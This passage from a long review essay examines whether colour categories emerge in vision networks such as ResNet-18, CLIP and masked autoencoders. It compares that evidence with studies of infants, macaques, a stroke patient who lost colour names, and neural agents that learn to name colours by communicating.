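The read-out now had 14 outputs, one per object, and during training each object appeared in a single narrow band of hues. Each of the seven colour categories contained two of these bands, one centred in each half. The read-out could identify objects by shape, colour or both, and the researchers wanted to know whether it would still follow the colour categories when it could get the answer without them. They trained it 100 times, giving the objects different colours each time, and then tested it with 80 new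 drawings of each object in all 100 hues.

Suppose strawberries were yellowish green in training and ducks were bluish green, with both colours in the green category. The read-out would usually still recognise a strawberry filled with the duck's bluish green. Performance dropped steeply in most cases when the new colour came from another category. The read-outs apparently used shape to separate objects whose colours shared a category, but relied heavily on colour to separate objects from different categories.

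This experiment comes closer than the others to the definition of categorical perception because of where the bands are. The two bands within a category are half its width apart. Neighbouring bands on opposite sides of a boundary are the same distance apart if the two categories are equally wide. At these comparable distances, the read-out generalised much more readily within a category than across a boundary. With an even code, performance should fall by similar amounts on both sides of the training band, even though one side is much nearer to a boundary. In the experiment, it stayed high up to the limits of the category.

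The comparison is inexact because the categories differ in width, so the distances are only roughly equal, and only in HSV hue. The researchers also chose the bands to fit the boundaries they had already found. A useful follow-up would rotate the 14 bands by a quarter of a category, so that some sat on the boundaries. If performance still dropped at the same hues, the case for those boundaries would be stronger.

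### The missing discrimination curve

All of these tests train a new read-out and examine how it groups colours. One reviewer criticised this and had hoped for more direct evidence. The study shows that boundaries largely stay in place when the training colours shift, and that read-outs generalise more easily within the resulting categories than across them. It does not plot how well the network discriminates neighbouring hues around the circle.

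The researchers could have produced such a curve without training anything, because they already had the frozen network and the images at 100 hues. They only needed to average the 512 activations at each hue and measure the distance from each average to the next. Peaks at the seven boundaries would have shown categorical perception in the sense that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use for networks, while a flat curve would have shown invariance without categorical perception.

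Without a new measurement, the distance each boundary moved across the 900 read-outs would give a rough estimate of how much faster the code changes at that boundary than around the training colours. The overlaps of 74 and 48 per cent can't provide this estimate because they combine all seven boundaries and don't show how far each one moved.

The estimate would be useful because the seven boundaries may differ greatly in sharpness. Most of the results described above could come from a network that changed ten times as fast between orange and yellow as within a colour category, but only a little faster between green and turquoise. Such a network would give stronger grounds for treating "orange" as a discrete feature than for treating "turquoise" as one.

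### Without colour names, but with object names

De Vries and colleagues present their result as evidence that a system can form colour categories without learning colour names. One reviewer was not convinced that this removes language from the explanation, and asked whether learning object labels is itself part of learning a language. The researchers reply in the published paper that the network never has to communicate about colour, only about objects, and that it only outputs labels and doesn't exchange information with anyone.

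Both points seem right to me as far as they go, but they concern different claims.

The boundaries are emergent in the sense that no training label was "green" or "blue", but they may still depend on which kinds of object people chose to name. When the researchers trained one of their control networks on photographs with randomly shifted hues, clear boundaries no longer appeared.

Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023), in *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, found that colour similarities in several networks, including a ResNet trained on ImageNet, differed greatly from people's judgements. This is compatible with networks sharing people's colour boundaries, since a network could divide the hue circle where people do and still differ from them on whether orange is closer to red or to yellow. A summary of Akbarinia's later work with the odd-one-out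 task, *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, reports that vision-only networks agree substantially with people and that vision-language models account for the remaining human data.

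## Do other networks and other measures find the same boundaries?

*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* reports seven boundaries, mainly from ResNet-18 and from read-outs trained on narrow bands of hue. Later researchers have changed the network, the colours and the measure, often all at once. The studies below test the looser claim that networks trained on visual tasks divide colours roughly where people do. None of them rechecks the seven positions one by one on the same hue circle.

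### Eight focal colours and 28 networks

Akbarinia, one of the researchers on the ResNet-18 study, made the widest comparison. He used the odd-one-out read-out described earlier, which assigns each test colour to a category through votes between pairs of human focal colours.

Each image contains one flat-coloured shape on a grey background. Akbarinia generated 2,904 shapes from a single formula and tested every colour with each combination of shape and pair of focal colours. There were 28 pairs, each shown with the two focal colours in both positions, for a total of 162,624 trials per test colour. The test colours were 320 Munsell chips, and he scored the 209 that two colour-naming studies place in one of eight categories: pink, red, orange, brown, yellow, green, blue and purple.

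Akbarinia took 28 frozen networks and attached read-outs at six depths in each. Two were ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes the representation of each patch using all the others. Two more had the same architectures but came from CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match photographs with their captions. The other 24 came from Taskonomy, a project that trained one architecture on many different visual tasks. CLIP can also be tested without a read-out, so he gave it eight captions of the form "This is a red shape" and recorded which one it scored as the best match.

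| Network or rule | Chips placed in the human category |
|---|---|
| CLIP, choosing among captions | 95% |
| CLIP, vision layers only | 89% |
| Best of the 24 task networks | 82% |
| Best ImageNet network | 76% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 68% |
| Nearest focal colour in RGB | 68% |
| Worst of the 24 task networks | 16% |

The network figures are for each network's best layer. Algorithms fitted to human naming data reach 92 to 98 per cent, so CLIP does about as well without such fitting.

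The reported figure for vision-only networks is 76 per cent in the paper's results, about 80 in its abstract, "over eighty" in its introduction and 85 on the project page, *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*. The figure used affects how much is left for language to explain. CLIP's vision layers are 13 points ahead of the best ImageNet network, but only 7 points ahead of the best task network, which also received no text.

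### What the focal colours contribute

The table shows a problem for the claim that ImageNet networks have human-like categories. A rule that simply picks the nearest focal colour in RGB does as well as ResNet-50, and the ImageNet transformer does better than the rule by about 17 chips out of 209.

The rule does well because its category centres come from people. Akbarinia computed each focal colour by averaging all the chips that people put in the category, then scored the rule against those same answers. He tried it in six colour spaces, including CIELAB and DKL, and it was wrong about 30 per cent of the time in each. With human centres, the rule will apparently get about 70 per cent of the chips right in almost any orderly arrangement of colours.

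A rainbow image on the project page shows the same thing for hue alone. When Akbarinia spaced the focal colours evenly along the rainbow, the RGB rule divided it into bands of equal width. With human focal colours, the same rule produced unequal bands and made blue and orange much too wide. So unequal bands are not evidence of a stretched code.

Akbarinia replies that the RGB rule matches people only weakly. When he counted only answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence, the rule's accuracy dropped to a third, while the networks' accuracy hardly changed. He concludes that the input colour space is not the main source of the categories.

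The reply has some force, but the result depends on how distance is converted into confidence. Suppose a chip is 40 units from focal green and 60 from focal blue. If each colour's weight is one divided by its distance, green gets 60 per cent. If the weight falls by a factor of *e* every 5 units, green gets 98 per cent. Both conversions favour green, but only the second passes the threshold. A read-out trained to classify clearly different colours correctly will also tend to give high confidence. It would be fairer to train the same read-out directly on the pixels and apply the same threshold to both.

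Some of the 24 task networks partly fill that gap. Akbarinia tested all 24 with the same kind of read-out and the same focal colours, and several scored close to chance. The procedure does not produce human-like categories from every network, so the high scores must depend partly on what the networks learned.

### Agreement before the votes are counted

For each chip, the odd-one-out test yields a table of how often each focal colour beat each of the others. The focal colour with the best average wins the chip, and the rest of the table is ignored. A nearly identical network can produce a different winner when the averages are close, so Akbarinia compared the full tables as well as the winners.

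Akbarinia found that the full tables were more alike than the winning categories. Across all the layers of the two CLIP and two ImageNet networks, the average rank correlation between tables was 0.63, while the winning category matched between pairs of layers for 54 per cent of chips. Between layers of the same network, the correlation was 0.72. Many of the task networks had very different winning categories, but the correlation between their tables was still about 0.65 for most tasks.

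He infers that networks share a continuous representation of colour and differ only when each chip is assigned to its highest-scoring category. That is plausible, although a correlation and a percentage of matches are not on the same scale. Two unrelated networks would agree on 12.5 per cent of chips by chance if the eight categories were equally common. If chance agreement is set to 0 and full agreement to 1, 54 per cent becomes 0.47. Part of the correlation is also easy to achieve, because any network that registers hue reasonably well will score green above red for a turquoise chip.

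The result weakens the case for reading boundaries off a map of winning categories. If small differences in a shared continuum can move a chip from one category to another, the map shows where the category with the most votes changes, and the network's response may be changing no faster there than anywhere else. Finding the network's own boundaries would require measuring how steeply the votes change from chip to chip.

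Akbarinia also compared the full tables with records of how consistently British and German adults name colours. The British and German data had a correlation of 0.67. CLIP's correlation with the human data was almost as high, at 0.65 for its caption choices and 0.63 for its vision layers. The ImageNet networks reached only 0.35, so they differ from people in more than where the winning category changes.

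### Which tasks produce human-like categories?

The 24 task networks are the best-controlled part of the study because they differ only in the task they were trained on. They all use a ResNet-50 encoder and the same set of about four million images, mostly of indoor scenes in 2,265 buildings.

Networks trained on semantic tasks, such as classifying objects or scenes, matched people best. Those trained on three-dimensional tasks, such as estimating depth, did moderately well. Those trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise from an image or rebuilding it from a compressed code, did worse than the RGB rule. Even when the task is edge detection in both cases, a network that detects edges in three-dimensional space has human-like categories, while one that detects them in the flat image does not.

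Depth estimation uses no object names, so a network can reach moderately human-like colour categories without them. This partly answers the reviewer who suspected that object labels had brought language into the ResNet-18 result. Akbarinia also takes this result as evidence against a special link between colour categories and object recognition, and suggests that the categories may help to separate objects from their backgrounds. Each task had only one network, though, so small differences in rank could come from chance in training.

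The two-dimensional networks' failure is odd, because a network that rebuilds images has to store colour to reproduce it. Their scores near chance could mean that they arrange colours very differently from people, or that the read-out never learned the odd-one-out task from their encoders. The read-out's accuracy on ordinary trials, which have a correct answer, would separate these explanations.

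Igali and Shamoi's result for reconstruction appears to be the opposite. Two of their eleven vision transformers were masked autoencoders (MAEs), which learn to fill in hidden patches of a photograph. The others learned from ImageNet labels, from captions, or by self-distillation, in which a network learns without labels to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The table gives the range for each type on pictures of shaded spheres in the colours of 330 Munsell chips.

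| Training | Networks | Match of clusters to categories | Correlation with graded categories | The same, after removing perceived difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden patches (MAE) | 2 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.47 |
| Self-distillation | 2 | 0.28 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| ImageNet labels | 2 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Captions | 5 | 0.27 to 0.34 | 0.44 to 0.56 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

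For the first measure, Igali and Shamoi clustered the activations and compared the clusters with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All eleven networks scored about the same. The MAEs stand out only on the graded measures, which use each chip's degrees of membership in the 86 overlapping categories.

Much of the apparent conflict with Akbarinia disappears when similar measures are compared. He asks which of eight categories best fits each chip, and on the measure closest to that, the MAEs have no clear advantage. The graded measures use all 54,285 pairs of chips, including many that differ mainly in lightness or saturation. A network can rank those pairs as people do without exaggerating the difference between green and blue.

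The reference's construction may also favour MAEs. Igali and Shamoi derive the degrees of membership from hue, saturation and intensity, which they compute from RGB. A network trained to predict pixel values may preserve RGB distances as a result. The correction for ΔE2000 doesn't remove any effect that RGB itself has on the reference. A second correction for distance in RGB would show how much of the MAEs' lead reflects human categories.

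Filling in hidden patches also differs from copying an image, which a network can do without representing what is in it. To predict the colour of a hidden patch, the network needs information about which surface the patch belongs to. That would put MAEs closer to Akbarinia's semantic and three-dimensional networks than to his autoencoder. The two studies also differ in architecture and training images, and Igali and Shamoi treat the MAE result as an association with a type of training, not as an effect of the objective alone.

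### Is the first layer categorical?

Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, come closest to plotting how well networks tell neighbouring hues apart around the hue circle, which De Vries and colleagues did not do. They showed 21 networks pairs of equal-luminance patches that differed only in hue, covering the whole CIELUV hue circle, and compared the activations at every layer with a normalised cosine similarity. From this they computed how discriminable the hues were and estimated which hues are typical of a category. The work is a conference poster whose abstract gives no numbers or boundary positions, so the result is promising but not yet established.

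The first layers of networks trained with and without language converged on categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow. Gokan and Shapiro attribute this to efficient coding of the input. But Akbarinia reports no categorical effect in the first layer of his networks, whatever their architecture or training.

Both can be right. If three categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow fill the hue circle, their boundaries lie somewhere between those colours. On a standard screen, the midpoints on the CIELUV circle are all within about 16 degrees of pure red, green and blue. People treat these colours as good examples of categories, so a layer with boundaries near them would split the human red, green and blue categories roughly in half. It would score badly on Akbarinia's test, as an early layer did when it assigned bluish pixels in the rainbow picture to red and brown. The test can detect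 only human-like categories, so "no human-like categories" would be a safer description of his first-layer result than "no categorical effect".

Cyan, magenta and yellow are also the corners of the RGB cube where two of the three channels are at full strength. The first-layer categories might therefore reflect the image format as well as the colours common in the images. Gokan and Shapiro add that residual networks, in which signals can skip layers, have systematically different categories. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are both residual networks, so boundaries in ResNet-18 may not carry over to other architectures.

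The studies disagree about later layers too. In Akbarinia's networks, the match with human colour categories is usually best at intermediate depth and never in the final layer. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, by contrast, found that categories a network is taught separate more and more with depth. De Vries and colleagues read out the last layer before the object scores, so Akbarinia's result means they probably did not choose the depth at which human-like colour categories are strongest.

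Igali and Shamoi found a third pattern, in which caption-trained networks' agreement with the graded categories was high at the input and fell steadily through the layers. Only the MAEs did not lose agreement towards the output. The pixels already contain a rough ordering of colours by similarity, so a measure of graded distance can be high from the start and decline as the network discards detail. Akbarinia's measure instead depends on whether chips are assigned to the right focal colours, which some processing can improve. Plotting a discriminability curve for every layer, using the same images and scale, would show whether any of these changes involve peaks at boundaries.

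### Small differences and changing shapes

Discrimination thresholds can also show whether networks treat some colour differences as larger than others. In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026) compared more than 50 networks with human thresholds around 18 reference hues, at four levels of colourfulness. For each reference, they took 250 colours inside the region that people can hardly distinguish from it and 250 outside. From these 500, they picked the 250 that a network placed nearest to the reference by cosine distance. They scored the network by dividing the number of colours in both the human set and the network's set by the number in either, so perfect agreement gives 1. The best network scored about 0.22, and they conclude that human-like thresholds do not emerge from current training.

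That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because a score of 0.22 is below chance. Picking 250 of the 500 colours at random would give an overlap of about 125 and a score of 125/375, or 0.33, whereas a score of 0.22 corresponds to an overlap of only about 90. Even a crude network, in which distance grew equally in all directions, should beat the random score, because the human region is centred on the reference. Either the scoring differed from the description or it contained an error. If the same fault affected every network, the ranking might still be informative. The autoencoders used in the image generator Stable Diffusion scored poorly, while self-supervised networks generally did well, which would fit the distinction between copying an image and filling in its gaps.

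Ehab and colleagues' maps of cosine distance in CIELAB are stretched in some directions and compressed in others, and the pattern changes with hue. This observation does not depend on the score. It shows that the networks do not space colours evenly relative to CIELAB. Discrimination peaks on that scale require uneven spacing, but uneven spacing does not show that the peaks fall at category boundaries.

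*The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports more human-like thresholds from trained linear read-outs of several networks. The read-outs reproduced the human pattern, in particular the difference between sensitivity to hue and to chroma. The networks had learned high-level tasks such as recognising objects or pairing images with text. These results may differ from those of Ehab and colleagues because a read-out can rely on a few activations, while cosine distance counts them all.

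All the tests so far rest on the assumption that a network represents colour the same way in every object. In *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks*, Taylor and Xu (2021) tested this assumption in five ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50. They showed the networks 50 objects, each in 12 colours of equal luminance and saturation. For each object, they measured how similar the activations were for each of the 66 pairs of colours, then correlated these similarities between objects.

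The lists were nearly the same for all objects in early layers but diverged in later ones, so two colours could be close together on one object and further apart on another. The divergence also appeared with plain silhouettes and, in a separate set of images, with simple oriented bars, so it does not require texture or a recognisable object. It was much smaller in 100 untrained copies each of AlexNet and ResNet-50. The trained networks also kept the colours of an object further apart than the untrained ones did, so colour had not simply faded in the later layers.

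Training on objects makes colour coding depend on shape even when colour doesn't help identify the object. Taylor and Xu tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which breaks the link between objects and their colours. The lists diverged at least as much, so the divergence doesn't depend on the network learning what colour each shape should have, such as yellow for bananas.

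This affects what a single list of hue boundaries can describe. Akbarinia adds up votes over 2,904 shapes, and the total could show a sharp boundary even if some shapes have boundaries at other hues. Adding up the votes could also blur several sharp boundaries into a gradual change. But the finding doesn't prove that boundaries move. Twelve colours around a circle are 30 degrees apart on average, too coarse to locate a boundary, and the correlation between lists can fall because of changes among colours that are far apart. De Vries and colleagues did find that their categories largely held when they replaced words with coloured drawings. Plotting a separate discrimination curve for each of several shapes would show how much of the structure they share.

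Results also depend on where the colour appears in the image. Igali and Shamoi trained read-outs to name the colour of either the main object or the background in about 7,700 natural images. In caption-trained networks, accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background. In the MAEs, the difference was 2 points or less. A patch that fills the whole image and a coloured shape on grey therefore do not test quite the same thing, especially when comparing networks trained with and without captions.

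### What does language add?

Akbarinia's figures suggest that vision alone produces most of the human color categories and language supplies the rest. For example, in the rainbow picture, an intermediate layer of one network divided the hues much as people do but put nearly all of the pink under purple. The caption test separated pink from purple.

Gokan and Shapiro reach a compatible but more specific conclusion, that language amplifies small distinctions networks already have without it rather than creating new categories. They report that language brings networks to a consensus about colour categories after very little training and makes the representation of colour more stable from layer to layer. If they are right, a vision-only network should already have a slight peak in discriminability between purple and pink, at the hue where CLIP changes its caption. If there were no peak there,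 language would have added the distinction.

CLIP also does best at matching people's similarity judgments. In a 2025 preprint, *Systematic comparison of color representations between humans and deep neural networks*, Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared 16 networks with people's judgments of how similar 93 colours are. According to Ehab and colleagues, only CLIP models matched the human data in fine detail. This fits with Nadler and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks and vision transformers differ greatly from human judgments.

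Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used two comparisons. The conventional one correlates the network's distances with the human ones, pair by pair. The other, Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, searches for the pairing of colours that best preserves the distances, without using any information about which colours are the same in the two sets. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) had applied this method to people and GPT-4. The method gives a matching rate, the share of colours paired with themselves. For 93 colours, random pairing would give about 1 per cent.

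The second comparison is much stricter and is sensitive to uneven spacing. If people and a network both represented hue as an even circle, their distances would agree exactly, but the alignment could rotate one circle against the other and fit just as well, mismatching most colours. A high matching rate requires irregularities that people and the network share. Wider spacing between green and blue would be one, but differences in lightness or saturation could also make a high matching rate possible. CLIP's success is therefore a reason to look for shared boundaries, but it does not measure them.

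Igali and Shamoi found no such advantage for language. Their caption-trained networks were no better than the others at matching categories and did much worse than the MAEs on the graded measures. Differences in method could account for this. Igali and Shamoi tested only the final image embedding in their main comparison, while Akbarinia picked the best of six layers. A caption-trained network is trained to make its final embedding match whole sentences, in which colour plays a small part.

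The results also depended on how the colours were drawn. On flat patches, the smaller CLIP model had a correlation of 0.40 with the graded categories, well below the 0.57 of an ImageNet transformer of similar size. On shaded spheres, both had a correlation of 0.56. OpenCLIP's score on the corrected measure fell from 0.16 on flat patches to −0.03 on spheres. Because the scores shift this much, a ranking of networks on one kind of picture is weak evidence about what language training does in general.

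CLIP's near-perfect score with captions also depends on which colours are in the test. Akbarinia left out black, white and grey because the backgrounds of his images are achromatic. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP handles these colours poorly. Asked for the background colour, CLIP was right 70 to 99 per cent of the time in most conditions, but when the background was achromatic and the object coloured, it was right only 5 per cent of the time and gave the object's colour instead. CLIP's accuracy in naming hues therefore doesn't show that it handles all colour words equally well.

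A more basic weakness of comparing CLIP with ImageNet networks is that they differ in more than language. CLIP also learned from far more images, and much more varied ones. Even if its captions explain its advantage, the colour words in them may not be the reason. A caption such as "a ripe tomato on a chopping board" describes more of the scene than an ImageNet label does, and Akbarinia's task networks show that changing the visual task alone can move the score from 16 to 82 per cent.

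An experimenter could separate these explanations by training three copies of one network on the same photographs, one with full captions, one with the colour words deleted from the captions, and one with no text. If human-like categories weakened in the second copy, the colour words would be responsible. If they weakened only in the third, the rest of the caption would be enough to maintain them. Measuring discriminability around the hue circle in each copy would also test Gokan and Shapiro's claim, because amplification should raise the existing peaks without shifting them to other hues.

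## Do colour categories arise without language in infants and monkeys?

De Vries and colleagues suggested that the ResNet-18 boundaries could explain why babies and some animals seem to group colours without words for them. If, as they propose, learning to recognise objects is enough to divide the hue circle, an animal that recognises objects well should divide it too, and animals of one species with similar experience should divide it in similar places.

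### What babies look at

Babies tend to look longer at new things. *Biological origins of color categorization* (Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues, 2017) used this tendency to map how infants group hues. Each baby was shown one hue repeatedly, then saw it beside a neighbouring hue. Skelton explains in Nursery World that a baby will look longer at the new hue if they see it as a different kind of colour, and will otherwise look at both equally. According to *Infants look longer at colours that adults like when colours are highly saturated*, which reanalysed the data, the babies were four to six months old, and separate groups saw 13 pairs drawn from 14 hues of constant lightness.

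The infants divided the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Skelton and colleagues took the hues from a chart already used to record colour names in 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, so they could compare the infants' categories directly with those names. The infants' divisions matched common divisions between colour words, and their groups formed around hues that are central to named categories in many languages.

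The study shows that babies grouped hues in an orderly way before they could speak. It tested recognition memory, so it does not show that their thresholds were lower at the boundaries. The eye offers a partial explanation for the grouping, because the boundaries lined up with the cone-opponent axes, which compare cone signals and could also explain the dips in adults' thresholds. ZME Science reports that four of the boundaries matched the four extremes of those signals. Five categories that fill a circle need five boundaries, so at least one needs another explanation. Skelton and colleagues claim only that biology "partly" organises the categories.

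If cone signals fix most of these boundaries, the infant results give little support to the idea that object recognition creates categories, because the retina and the cells just after it compare cone signals long before the brain identifies an object. *Color categorization in infants* (Maule and Franklin, 2019) suggests that colour words later form at these early discontinuities. ResNet-18 has no cones, so any boundaries it shares with infants would need a different cause.

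Brain measurements complicate the retinal explanation slightly. In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016) shone near-infrared light through the scalp to track blood oxygen in infants of five to seven months. The signal in regions towards the side of the brain rose more when green alternated with blue than when two greens alternated, although the colours in each pair were equally far apart in CIELAB. The occipital region at the back of the head, where visual signals first reach the cortex, showed no such difference. This suggests that the effect arises at a later stage of processing, but CIELAB describes adult vision, and the two pairs may not have looked equally different to a baby.

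These infants had no colour words, but all of them had seen colours before they were tested. A five-month-old has already spent five months in rooms that adults furnished. ZME Science notes that the babies in Skelton and colleagues' study all lived in the UK and probably saw similar toys and wallpaper, so they may have learned their categories from their surroundings.

### Four macaques and 209,456 choices

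Macaques have almost the same cones as people and similar visual circuits, but no language. Researchers claimed in 1979 that macaques have human-like colour categories, but their experiment made comparisons between categories easier than those within them. A later study found a blue–green boundary in people and none in baboons, but tested only that part of the hue circle. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested the whole circle in *The origin of color categories*.

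The study used 64 hues of equal luminance and saturation, evenly spaced in CIELUV. A monkey saw a coloured disc for 750 milliseconds, then a grey screen for 600 to 900 milliseconds, and then four discs. It earned a drink by looking at the disc identical to the first. Four monkeys completed 209,456 trials over 232 sessions.

An exact match was always available, so any categories would show only in the monkeys' mistakes. The researchers assumed that wrong answers lean towards a category's centre. A monkey with a category centred on green, for example, should mistake both yellowish and bluish greens for a purer green. Earlier experiments with the same logic, in which people matched a colour by choosing from a continuous ring, found four such centres: pink, orange, green and blue.

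A first analysis found two centres in the monkeys, one at peach and one at teal, but uneven spacing in the colour scale could have produced them. Suppose that each step to the right of some hue looks like 1 unit of difference to the monkey and each step to the left looks like 2, and that the monkey wrongly picks a hue 1 unit away on 12 per cent of trials, one 2 units away on 6 per cent and one 4 units away on 1 per cent. Counting two steps on each side, its average choice will lie 0.16 steps to the right of the correct hue. This bias arises without any category, because the hues on the right look more similar to the correct one.

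The two explanations predict different errors. If the hues are unevenly spaced, a monkey should mistake hue A for hue B as often as it mistakes B for A. If the monkey has a colour category, it should mistake a hue near the category's edge for one near the centre more often than the reverse. Garside and colleagues built a model of each explanation, both with 66 adjustable parameters, and a simpler model with neither feature. They scored the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

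| Data | Neither | Categories | Uneven spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four macaques together | 199,397 | 198,005 | 196,792 |
| One macaque with an extra bias towards pea green | 97,181 | 96,352 | 95,242 |
| People, matching on a colour ring | 76,563 | 74,864 | 75,585 |

Uneven spacing explained the macaques' shared biases better than the category model did, including in all 100 repeats of the comparison on resampled trials. The category model did better for people, although the researchers think that both causes contribute. They conclude that people, unlike macaques, have consensus colour categories.

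The animal in the second row had a bias towards pea green that the others lacked, and its confusions around that hue were lopsided. Garside and colleagues call this a private category. They argue that it shows monkeys can form colour categories, and that the method would have detected shared ones. But the uneven-spacing model fits this animal's data better overall, so the evidence for a category comes from only one part of the hue circle. This was also the only animal with a small lesion in its visual cortex, and it saw the discs in a different arrangement from the others. The result shows that the method can detect a category of that strength, but it might miss a weaker one shared by all four animals.

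The monkeys' practice is a more serious worry. Each monkey completed between about 24,500 and 76,000 trials, and the researchers rewarded only exact matches. Witzel and Gegenfurtner's category effect was absent in people who had spent long hours judging tiny colour differences, and training may have removed any such effect in the monkeys too. Garside and colleagues reply that feedback didn't remove the monkeys' biases, but most of those biases came from the spacing of the colours, which feedback would not change. The private category is better evidence against this worry, since it survived more than 54,000 trials. The researchers also gave the four-choice task to 72 people online and again found four biases, but these people got no feedback and completed at most 2,000 trials each. People who trained as long as the monkeys, with the same rewards, would make a fairer comparison.

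*Human and primate categorical understanding of color* (Lindsey and Brown, 2025) is a commentary on the study, published in the same journal. Garside and colleagues had used earlier work by Lindsey and Brown to explain why the matching task finds four or five categories in humans when English has eight basic terms for chromatic colours. Those four or five categories lie in regions of colour space that speakers of different languages name with unusual consistency, so the task may detect only the most useful categories.

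### Nine years with coloured objects

If categories depend on which colours matter to an animal, training should be able to create them. Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026) trained two monkeys over nine years to associate twelve flat shapes with their colours (*Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement...*, a conference poster). The colours were six hues, evenly spaced in CIELUV, each at two levels of luminance. The monkeys then did a matching task with 83 colours that had nothing to do with the shapes.

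Each monkey showed between four and six biases, compared with two in control animals, as expected if familiar coloured objects produce categories. But the count comes from the same type of analysis that had found two false categories in the earlier monkeys. When Feibes and colleagues used the more sensitive modelling to separate categories from uneven spacing, the results were inconclusive. The biases also fell at somewhat different hues in the two animals, although both had learned the same objects. Experience with objects may well have changed how these monkeys match colours, but with only two animals it is too early to say that it gave them categories, or that any such categories were the same in both.

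The monkeys' training also differed from object recognition. They had to learn which colour went with which shape, so colour was always relevant, whereas an ImageNet network can often classify images without using it. Colour is also relevant to female zebra finches in the wild, because the colour of a male's beak affects their choice of mate. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* cites evidence that they perceive the orange-to-red range of male beaks categorically. Colour categories evidently don't require language in every species, but the finch evidence covers only this narrow range of colours.

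### A man who could sort colours he could not name

Studies of adults can also separate categories from words. In *Color Categorization Independent of Color Naming*, Siuda-Krzywicka, Witzel and colleagues (2019) studied RDS, a man who had lost much of his ability to name colours after a stroke in the back left of his brain. He correctly named 34 per cent of chromatic patches, compared with 93 per cent for people of similar age and background. He did far better with black, white and grey. He often worked out a name by thinking of an object: "this is the color of blood; it must be red."

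To test whether RDS could categorise colours without naming them, the researchers showed him two discs, each split into two colours. One disc might hold two blues and the other a brown and a red, and he had to pick the one whose colours belonged to the same category. He scored 80 per cent and the comparison group scored 90, where guessing would give 50. In another task with the same displays, he heard a colour name and had to find the matching disc. He scored 76 per cent on that task and the comparison group scored 99. His success with a display on one task did not predict his success with it on the other, so he was probably not using the names he had left to sort the colours.

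The scans fit this interpretation. The stroke had damaged the colour regions in the left hemisphere and disconnected those in the right from the language system, so the intact right regions could presumably still sort colours that RDS could no longer name. But RDS was in his fifties and had used colour words all his life. His case shows that an adult can use colour categories without retrieving their names, but leaves open whether he could have acquired the categories without learning the names.

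Semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of what words and things mean, produces roughly the opposite pattern. In *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming of secondary but not primary colours*, patients with the disease could still distinguish similar colours but had trouble grouping different shades. They could still name red, green, blue and yellow but had trouble naming the colours in between. Together the two cases suggest that adult colour categories depend more on general knowledge about colours than on access to a particular word.

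### Categories as a code for communication

The rival account starts from a trade-off that speakers face. They need more than one colour word for colour naming to be useful, but a word for every shade, though precise, would make the language impossibly large. In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues devised a way to measure this trade-off. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues explain and use it in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021).

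The complexity of a naming system is the information, in bits, that a word carries about the speaker's intended meaning. Accuracy is the information that a listener gets from the word about the colour. An efficient system minimises complexity − β × accuracy, where β, which is at least 1, sets the weight given to accuracy. Solving this for every β gives a curve of the best accuracy at each level of complexity. If a language splits colours into equally common categories with sharp edges, its complexity is 1 bit for two categories and 2 bits for four. The World Color Survey, which recorded colour naming in 110 languages, used 330 colours, and a system with a separate name for each would have a complexity of about 8.4 bits.

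Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real languages lie close to the curve, and *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* replicated the result. The languages also cluster towards its simple end. Chaabouni and colleagues then tested whether two networks would develop such systems by themselves. One network, the speaker, received a colour and sent one of 1,024 possible words. The other, the listener, used the word to choose which of two colours the speaker had received. The only training signal was whether the listener chose correctly.

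The resulting systems were about as efficient and as simple as human languages, with complexities between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, the latter corresponding to seven equally common categories. The speakers had enough words to name every colour separately but did not, even though this led to some mistakes. In one version of the game, the simplest system the researchers could construct that always succeeded had a complexity of 3.75 bits, while the best pair of networks used 2.68 bits and succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers let messages blend several words during training, the systems became more complex and eventually inefficient. They conclude that sending discrete words itself keeps the systems simple.

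On this account, a boundary between colour words needs no counterpart in perception. Two speakers who saw hue as a perfectly even circle would still have to switch from one word to another somewhere. The theory also only partly determines where the boundaries fall. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) shows that many highly efficient systems look unlike human ones, and offers this as a partial explanation of how Chaabouni and colleagues' networks could name colours efficiently but differently from humans. In its simulations, networks came closer to human systems when they both communicated and learned the language from earlier networks over successive generations than when they did only one of these.

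De Vries and colleagues reply that such models succeed because they capture how useful colours are for picking out objects, and this has some support. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* derived colour classes from photographs by choosing the divisions that best identify an object from its average colour alone. Its model involves no communication, yet it had some success in finding classes like those in human languages.

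But the reply does not work against every communication model. In Chaabouni and colleagues' main experiment, every colour was equally likely to be the target, and the networks never saw an object. Usefulness for objects therefore cannot explain why the networks' colour systems were efficient. It could still explain why human languages have some efficient systems rather than others, which efficiency alone does not explain.

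### Do the monkeys contradict the networks?

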